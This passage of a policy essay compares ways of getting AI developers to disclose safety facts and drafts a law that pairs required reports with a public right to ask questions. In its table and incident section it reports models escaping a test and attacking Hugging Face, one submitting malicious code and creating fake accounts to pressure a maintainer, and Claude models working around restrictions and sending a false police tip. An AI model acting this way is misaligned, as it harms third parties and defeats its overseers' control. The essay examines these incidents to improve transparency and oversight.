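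Of the councils that received the formal request, 20.6 percent replied within two months, compared with 9.2 percent of those that received the informal one. The legal right more than doubled the response rate, yet nearly four in five councils did not reply to a request that the law required them to answer. Some emails probably went to junk folders, many councils rely on one part-time clerk, and the researchers sent no reminders.

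The experiment also allows a rough comparison of asking with publishing. Before it began, 10 percent of the councils already had the chart on their websites. About 12 percent of those that received a formal request sent the chart or a direct link to it. A single emailed request with legal force was therefore only slightly more likely to obtain this document than checking the council's website.

Response rates were much higher in the Netherlands, where 89 percent of municipalities answered a formal request for the same kind of chart and 65 percent answered an informal one. Dutch municipalities are far larger than English parishes and have more staff to handle requests.

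The consequences of ignoring a request also seem to affect whether officials respond. Worthy and colleagues describe an Indian experiment in which people used the country's right-to-information law to speed up their voter registration. This worked almost as well as a bribe, because officials feared that ignoring a request would damage their careers. In the United States, researchers sent questions to 132 federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act and found them much less responsive than they had been to similar questions from a congressional committee.

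All these experiments tested governments, and the English and Dutch ones used requests for a harmless document. An AI developer has more reason to resist a question about a failed safety test. It also has lawyers who would recognise a legal request and know the consequences of ignoring it. The legal right might therefore increase the number of replies from developers more than it did for parishes, but improve the content of those replies less.

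### Government AI registers and FOI

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use and must also answer FOI requests about them, so researchers could compare what each reveals. No systematic comparison seems to exist, but a British case shows how much a register can leave out. In February 2024, the UK government said all its departments would have to use a public register of algorithmic tools. That November, the Guardian reported that the register listed only nine tools, none from the welfare system, the Home Office or the police.

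A week or so later, the newspaper reported on an internal analysis that the Department for Work and Pensions had released under the FOI Act. The department had found that a machine-learning program for vetting benefit claims wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. An accurate register entry might have mentioned the program without including this result. But the request worked partly because campaigners already knew the program existed, and with a complete register, more people would know which programs to ask about. The British register has grown since then, so the same comparison might have a different result today.

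### How eight safety facts of 2026 became public

Tracing how important facts became public is another way to compare the routes. The table lists eight facts that emerged in 2026. Each concerns a named frontier developer, bears on at least one of the six questions, and has a record of how it came out. Where events were similar, the table includes only the best documented, so it omits the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon after OpenAI's. It also omits what Protect Democracy learned from its FOI request about the White House framework, because those findings concerned the government's conduct.

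| Month | Safety fact | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, according to the Midas Project, its framework required | Required documents |
| June | The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Regulator's order |
| July | Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests | Voluntary answer to a survey |
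| July | OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Voluntary report, after the victim had detected the attack |
| August | OpenAI's unreleased Astra reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks | Voluntary report |
| October | Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test | Government test |
| October | Claude models took unintended actions on real websites | Voluntary report |
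| November | Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest internal models were safe to release | Leak to the press |

The attack by Mythos 5 happened in July, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the model with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Government testers can publish such a result even if it embarrasses the developer, but in this case the institute also had to explain an accident in its own test.

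Anthropic's report of October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers both tests and everyday work inside the company. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Fortune reported that in July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A right to ask might not have shortened that delay much, because Anthropic could not have disclosed the event before noticing it.

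On November 24 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot easily check such an account, but no developer has to disclose in a safety document whether its staff trust the models. Leaks also depend on people who may be taking a risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff agreements contain confidentiality clauses that could affect some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators.

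Only one of the eight facts came from documents that the law requires, and none came through a legal right to ask. Developers voluntarily disclosed four, including one in answer to a survey, although Hugging Face had already detected one of the incidents. Five of the eight facts concern models during tests or internal use, for which the American laws either require no report or require one only to the state.

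This count understates what both legal routes can reveal. It favours surprising facts over the test results in ordinary model cards, which tell readers a great deal but seldom make news. Hardly anyone has had a legal right to ask, so the absence of that route from the table is no evidence that it would fail. The table also cannot include anything that developers have kept secret.

### What each route can answer

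The next table shows how far each of the four existing routes can answer the six questions about safety practice. It assumes a large American developer and covers only what the law provides, since a developer can always volunteer more. "Answered" would mean that a person can normally get a specific answer. "Partly" means that the answer is general, or that getting it depends on luck or a disputed reading of the law. "Unreachable" means that the route excludes the question, that nobody has to record the answer, or that the law keeps the relevant records secret.

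| Question | Published documents | Norwegian information request | GDPR access request | FOI request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities did the developer test, and with what results? | Partly: summaries only | Partly: if the act covers harm to users | Unreachable: the tests are not about the requester | Partly: if a government tested the model and no exemption applies |
| What result would stop a release? | Partly: thresholds are public but can be vague | Partly: if the act covers harm to users | Unreachable: not personal data | Partly: if the developer told an official |
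| Did the developer skip a step of its framework? | Partly: a reader can find gaps but not their cause | Partly: if the step protects human rights | Unreachable: not personal data | Partly: if an official asked about it |
| Which incidents occurred? | Partly: anonymised yearly totals from the states | Partly: strongest if somebody was harmed | Partly: only records about the requester | Partly: incident reports are exempt in three states, but related letters may not be |
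| How does the company use models internally? | Partly: general policy only | Unreachable: usually too far from human rights and working conditions | Unreachable: not personal data | Unreachable: the states keep the risk summaries secret |
| What staff and computing power go to safety? | Unreachable: no duty to publish | Unreachable: outside the act's subject | Unreachable: not personal data | Unreachable: no duty to tell a government |

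None of the 24 cells is marked "answered". Published documents come closest to answering the first two questions, because large developers must summarise their test results and state their danger thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause development. A reader may therefore know a developer's threshold without knowing whether reaching it would stop a release.

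The Norwegian act is the best for learning about incidents by asking, because the usual grounds for refusing a request don't apply to known harm to fundamental human rights. But the act doesn't cover many AI developers, and a model's escape would probably not qualify if it hurt no one. That escape might be counted in the states' yearly totals, but without the developer's name.

Most cells in the FOI column depend on what officials have already asked. This makes government testers and regulators more useful to the public than the table suggests, because every written question they send a developer creates a record that somebody can request later.

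The bottom row is empty partly because no route was designed to fill it, but companies may not answer a direct question either. The AI Safety Index survey asked companies roughly how many technical staff were in each of their safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams or research areas without giving numbers, and Meta named its teams and linked to a report. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+".

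## Drafting a law that uses both

No existing route reliably gives the public a specific answer to any of the six questions about safety practice. A lawmaker could improve on this by keeping the scheduled documents that California, New York and Illinois require and adding a right to ask developers about whatever those documents leave out. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, specifies in detail what developers must publish but gives nobody a right to ask them questions.

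### Who may ask

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 lets people request records from private companies, but only records they need to exercise or protect a right. This condition discourages idle requests, but it also lets a company contest a request before revealing anything. When a community group asked the steelmaker ArcelorMittal for its environmental master plan, the company fought the request through two courts, and the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled for the group in 2014. Under a similar condition, someone who fears that an AI model could help terrorists would struggle to name a personal right that the model's test results would protect.

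The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to request data from large platforms and requires the platforms to publish regular transparency reports. Allowing only researchers to request data keeps the number of requests low and makes it safer to share sensitive data, but it excludes most journalists and campaigners. Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, about two years after opening the case.

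Norway's Environmental Information Act gives the widest access. According to Avosetta's *Free Access to environmental information* (2015), people have a right under the act to get environmental information directly from private businesses, and making people state an interest first would go against the act. An AI safety law should follow this model. If the law also makes every answer public, it matters little who asked.

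### Which developers must answer

Applying the same size test to both duties is simplest. The American states use a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, which misses a laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything. Under Ball's bill, safety duties apply once a developer has spent $1 billion on frontier research over 36 months. A law could cover any developer that meets either test. It would exempt small developers, which is reasonable if each answer takes a day of staff time, though a small company may also train a dangerous model.

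The law should cover any developer that offers its models to people in the country, as the GDPR does. If it covered foreign companies only if they were liable to tax in the country, as Norway's Transparency Act does, it would exempt many developers. The regulator should also publish a list of the companies covered, because outsiders can rarely check how much a company spends on research.

### Topics and deadline

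If the law lists every topic people can ask about, developers can prepare, but nobody can ask about what the lawmaker overlooked, which is also the main weakness of scheduled disclosure. The Norwegian environmental act instead uses a broad definition, covering facts and assessments about the environment, including what products contain and how a business operates. An AI law could similarly cover a model's dangerous abilities, tests, safeguards, incidents and internal use, and the resources that go to safety. It could name the six questions as examples that always qualify, so that a developer can't call them irrelevant. An American drafter might limit requests to facts and existing assessments, because courts may be stricter about a duty to make predictions.

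Norwegian public authorities have 15 working days to provide environmental information, or two months if the request would take a disproportionate amount of work. Engineers at an AI developer need some time to check an answer, but if they take too long, the model it describes may be outdated. Giving developers 20 working days, with one extension of the same length if they state a reason, seems a fair compromise.

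### Exemptions and known harm

If the law exempts trade secrets absolutely, developers will use the exemption constantly. Weighing secrecy against the public interest in each case is fairer but less predictable. In 2010, Norway's Supreme Court decided a case under the environmental act in which an environmental group had asked a forest owner for information about old-growth forest at some 2,500 locations. The court did not accept that commercial secrecy protected the information, and it ruled that the owner had to supply the maps on paper or as electronic files, not merely let the group look at them in its offices. A developer might similarly offer to show test results to visitors instead of supplying copies, so an AI law should specify in advance whether that is enough.

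A drafter must also decide whether known harm overrides the exemptions. South Africa's act requires disclosure of evidence of a serious breach of the law, or of an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment, if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm from disclosure. The word "imminent" would exclude many AI risks. The Norwegian environmental act always gives access to information about pollution that harms health and about measures to prevent it, at least when public authorities hold the information. Even so, Avosetta reports that journalists had trouble finding out which chemicals mining companies had released into fjords. To be useful, an override also needs a quick means of enforcement.

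For AI, the override should cover the basic facts of any incident the developer knows about: which model was involved, what it did, whom it affected and what the developer changed afterwards. It should also cover near misses, such as a model escaping from a test without harming anyone. Ball's bill also counts the first time a model reaches a danger threshold as an incident, which would cover an event like Astra's. Details that would help someone repeat an attack could stay secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.

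### A duty to keep records

A right to existing records encourages a company to write less down. Norway's Barne- og familiedepartementet reports that one participant at its consultation meeting praised the environmental act for matching its duty to inform with a duty to know. Under that act, a company can't avoid a question by staying ignorant of the subject.

An AI law could do the same by requiring developers to record every test that their safety framework calls for, its result, any step they skipped and why, and who approved the release. It would be sensible to require them to keep these records for at least five years, since the American laws already require developers to keep unredacted documents that long. Ball's bill would also make some developers keep a public archive of every version of the document that describes how their models should behave, with a reason for each change. If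 the same rule applied to safety frameworks, readers would no longer need an internet archive to find old promises.

The extra paperwork adds work, and engineers may word records defensively if they expect outsiders to read them. But a company that cannot say who approved a dangerous model has a problem with accountability as well as disclosure.

### Publishing answers and limiting bulk requests

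If each answer goes only to the person who asked, a developer may have to answer the same question hundreds of times. Several Norwegian civil-society organisations want a searchable public portal for the accounts companies publish under the Transparency Act. One company told KPMG that answering all customers' questions once and sharing the answers would save work. A public register of answers to safety questions would make the answers searchable and save developers from repeating them.

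AI has made this more urgent. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* explains that the effort of writing a request once limited access, and that language models remove this effort. mySociety fears that public bodies will respond with poorly planned new barriers, and recommends turning private benefits into shared ones.

The evidence so far concerns governments. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes companies that collect public records to find sales leads. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send roughly 180,000 requests a year to American public bodies. NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate on every working day, it would send about 2.5 million a year, more than the record 1.7 million that federal agencies received in total in fiscal year 2025. Some states have responded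 by making it easier to refuse requests.

Individuals use AI too. The researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI had written all or part of at least 29 percent of the requests that the US Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports a British poll by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in which about 12 percent of people said they had made an FOI request because an AI suggested it. An ICO director told members of parliament that he couldn't say definitively whether AI had caused a large rise in complaints to the office. Scottish Legal News' *Surge in FOI appeals prompts warning* reports a 13 percent rise in requests to Scottish public bodies in a record year, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

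Researchers call swamping public bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding", according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary of the British newspaper's reporting. AI developers would be an obvious target, since many people dislike them and anyone who wanted to flood them could use AI to write the requests.

Refusing requests because AI wrote them would be a mistake. Under the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using AI does not by itself make a request invalid, even if the request cites court cases that don't exist. The guidance also reports officials' complaints that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to understand, but AI can help someone without a lawyer write a precise question.

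A drafter has several ways to limit the volume:

- A fee for each request would stop cheap flooding, but it would deter students more than companies.
- A yearly limit per person is fairer, but a flooder can invent names unless the law ends anonymous requests.
- The law could bar bulk requests for commercial purposes, which would have removed many of the American ones, though a sales company can hide its purpose.
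- The developer could answer identical questions once, in the register, and send later requesters a link.

The last option does the least harm to genuine requesters. It works only if the register groups questions by meaning, because an AI can word the same question in many ways. It also needs a rule against grouping questions that differ in substance, such as "Did you test the model?" and "Did you test the final version?"

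The law should set these limits rather than leave them to whoever has to answer. Miller reports that the ICO recently reprimanded a public body that had decided on its own to "suspend" a requester's rights, and that it took enforcement action against a council over its backlog.

### Appeals and penalties

A requester who is refused needs someone who can overrule the refusal. Courts can do this but are slow and expensive. A regulator is cheaper, but if it can choose its cases, as Norway's Consumer Authority can, it will leave many complaints unresolved. Norway's environmental act has a separate appeals board for disputes with private parties. The board's decisions are binding and enforceable, and can be appealed to the courts. By 2015 only the forest case had gone to court, which may mean that the board settles disputes well or that few people can afford to continue. For AI, such a board would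 need technical experts and the power to read everything the developer withheld.

Penalties may be delayed if the law tells a regulator to negotiate first. Norway's Consumer Authority must try to persuade companies to comply, including through negotiation, and it says that some use the talks to delay, with repeated requests for extensions and tiny adjustments. Barne- og familiedepartementet's *Forslag til endringer i markedsføringsloven og åpenhetsloven* (2026), a consultation paper from June, proposes removing the reference to negotiation to make clear that the authority can penalise an obvious breach without negotiating first. The counterargument is that guidance often works faster than a fine, and the ministry expects the authority to keep using guidance in many cases.

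An AI law could allow a fine for the first clear breach but let a developer correct a minor technical fault within 30 days, as Ball's bill does for its publication duties. Fines should be a percentage of worldwide turnover, like the DSA's, which can reach 6 percent. The fine for a false answer should be higher than the fine for a refusal, because a requester can see a refusal and appeal it.

### What answering would cost

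The figures below are illustrative assumptions for one large developer. They leave out the cost of the safety tests themselves, which the developer should run anyway. All staff time costs $150 an hour.

- The yearly document takes 400 hours: 250 to collect and check facts, 100 to write and 50 for legal review.
- A request that the developer answers individually takes eight hours: one to log and interpret it, four to find and check the facts, one to write and two for legal review.
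- With a public register, a new question takes ten hours, because the developer also has to prepare the answer for publication. A repeated question takes 15 minutes.
- The number of new questions grows more slowly than the number of requests. There are 60 among 100 requests, 200 among 1,000 and 400 among 10,000.

| Yearly task | Hours without a register | Cost without a register | Hours with a register | Cost with a register |
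|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 400 | $60,000 | Same | Same |
| 100 requests | 800 | $120,000 | 610 | $91,500 |
| 1,000 requests | 8,000 | $1.2 million | 2,200 | $330,000 |
| 10,000 requests | 80,000 | $12 million | 6,400 | $960,000 |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, answering 10,000 requests without a register would occupy about 45 full-time employees and cost 2.4 percent of revenue. A register would cut that cost to 0.2 percent. The saving comes entirely from repeated questions, and if all 10,000 requests were different, the register would make the work more expensive.

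Eight hours may be an overestimate. According to Logikcull's *How FOIA Teams are Fighting AI with AI*, US agencies received 1.5 million FOI requests in fiscal year 2024 and spent $723.4 million on FOI work. That is about $480 per request, compared with $1,200 in this example. But answering a question about a safety test takes an engineer and probably a lawyer, and many requests to governments are simpler.

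Forecasts of this kind tend to be too low. KPMG estimated that the Transparency Act cost Norwegian companies roughly three times the official forecast. Tripling the figures here would raise the cost of 10,000 requests to $2.9 million with a register and $36 million without one.

But the factor of three is very rough. KPMG estimated companies' costs rather than collecting actual figures. It asked how many working days each duty took, with answers in broad bands such as 5 to 20 days, and multiplied the time by an average labour cost. The size groups in its survey did not match those in the forecast, which KPMG had helped to prepare in five weeks. The forecast also assumed that companies were further along with this work than many were. Some large companies would have done part of the work without the act, and costs may fall once routines are in place.

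The figure also covers the whole act, and six of the eight duties in the survey were steps of due diligence, so it is a poor measure of the burden of disclosure alone. The survey's separate answers on requests and the annual account are more useful for that. Among the largest companies, 66 percent spent at least five working days on information requests in 2023, and 88 percent spent that long on the annual account. More than half of the smaller companies spent a day or less on requests, and nearly half had received none. Requests therefore took little time mostly because there were few of them, and a drafter can't count on that now that an AI can write them.

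### Attackers, rivals and organised groups

Some answers, like some incident reports, could help attackers. Delaying publication helps when the developer can fix the weakness, but some weaknesses persist. For those, an outside body could read the full answer in confidence and publish a short finding, such as "the developer ran the test, and its public summary is fair". The public would then have to trust the reviewers, many of whom will have worked for developers, and the reviewers' files would become a target for theft. Even so, a finding from someone who has seen the evidence is more useful than an answer redacted by the developer.

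Rivals would read the register closely. KPMG found a related problem in Norway, where some companies said they did worse in public tenders when they were open about problems in their supply chains. They could lose to competitors that had looked less carefully. A duty on every large developer reduces this disadvantage, because rivals must by law answer the same question if asked. It doesn't remove the disadvantage, since the developer with the best methods has the most to lose from describing them. The law can require developers to disclose their results while letting them withhold their methods, but developers it doesn't cover would still gain an advantage.

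Another objection is that a right to ask mainly serves organised groups, as Norway's Transparency Act has so far. Use of the country's online register of government documents was more mixed in 2011. Professional use made up 61 percent, more than half of it by journalists, while 28 percent was private and 7 percent was for nonprofits. Four in five users were repeat users. Many people may be content to let specialists ask for them, and a public register at least lets them read the answers. But the specialists still choose the subjects, and a campaign group may prefer a question that embarrasses a company to one whose answer would be more informative to the public.

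### A combined design

The two methods would work best if what people ask for changed what developers have to publish. One possible arrangement is this:

1. Each large developer publishes its safety framework and a report for every new model, as the American laws require. It adds direct answers to the six questions, each with a figure, a fact, or a yes or no.
2. Anyone may ask a further question through a public register that the regulator runs. The register first shows any existing answer, and the person can say that it does not settle the question.
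3. The developer answers a new question within 20 working days. The answer appears in the register, with a reason for each omission. Dangerous details go to the appeals board in confidence.
4. Anyone may appeal against an omission or an evasive answer. The board decides within 30 working days, and its decision is binding.
5. Once a year the regulator reviews the questions. If at least 50 verified people have asked a question, or people have put it to three or more developers, it becomes a required item in every developer's next report, unless the regulator explains why it should not.
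6. A required item lapses after three years unless the regulator renews it.

People could still ask anonymously under this design, but only verified people would count towards the 50. That figure is a guess, so the regulator should be able to change it. The three-developer option gives a chance to technical questions that few people would think to ask.

Google DeepMind, for example, has admitted that it changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. Under the combined design, one person could have asked about such changes soon after the release, and the answer would have appeared in the register. Others could then have asked OpenAI and Anthropic the same question. From the following year, every model report would have to state whether and how the developer changed the model after testing, even if no lawmaker had thought of the question in advance.

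The reports could grow until nobody reads them. Companies report under Germany's supply-chain law through a standard online form. KPMG notes complaints that the form, at 15 pages, is still a burden, and doubts that such forms suit judgements about risk. Letting old items lapse would help, but a regulator may find it safer to renew everything.

Interest groups could also manipulate the yearly review. A campaign or a rival could easily recruit fifty verified people. The regulator can guard against this by rejecting questions, but a regulator close to the industry could also reject the most revealing ones.

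Developers would adapt too. Once a question becomes a required item, their lawyers can perfect a vague answer and reuse it for every model. Some might skip a test to avoid the question, so the regulator would have to make the most important tests compulsory. If the appeals board is short of money, it will miss its 30-day deadline as often as American agencies now miss the legal deadlines for FOI requests. AI could take over some routine work, such as acknowledging requests and sorting duplicate documents, which the Knight First Amendment Institute article on FOI classifies as low-risk tasks. The board's members would still have to decide what a developer may withhold.

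False answers are the hardest problem. In a yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require, an auditor could compare a random sample of answers with the records the developer would have to keep. If staff falsified the records or never made them, the truth would probably come out only if an employee reported it.
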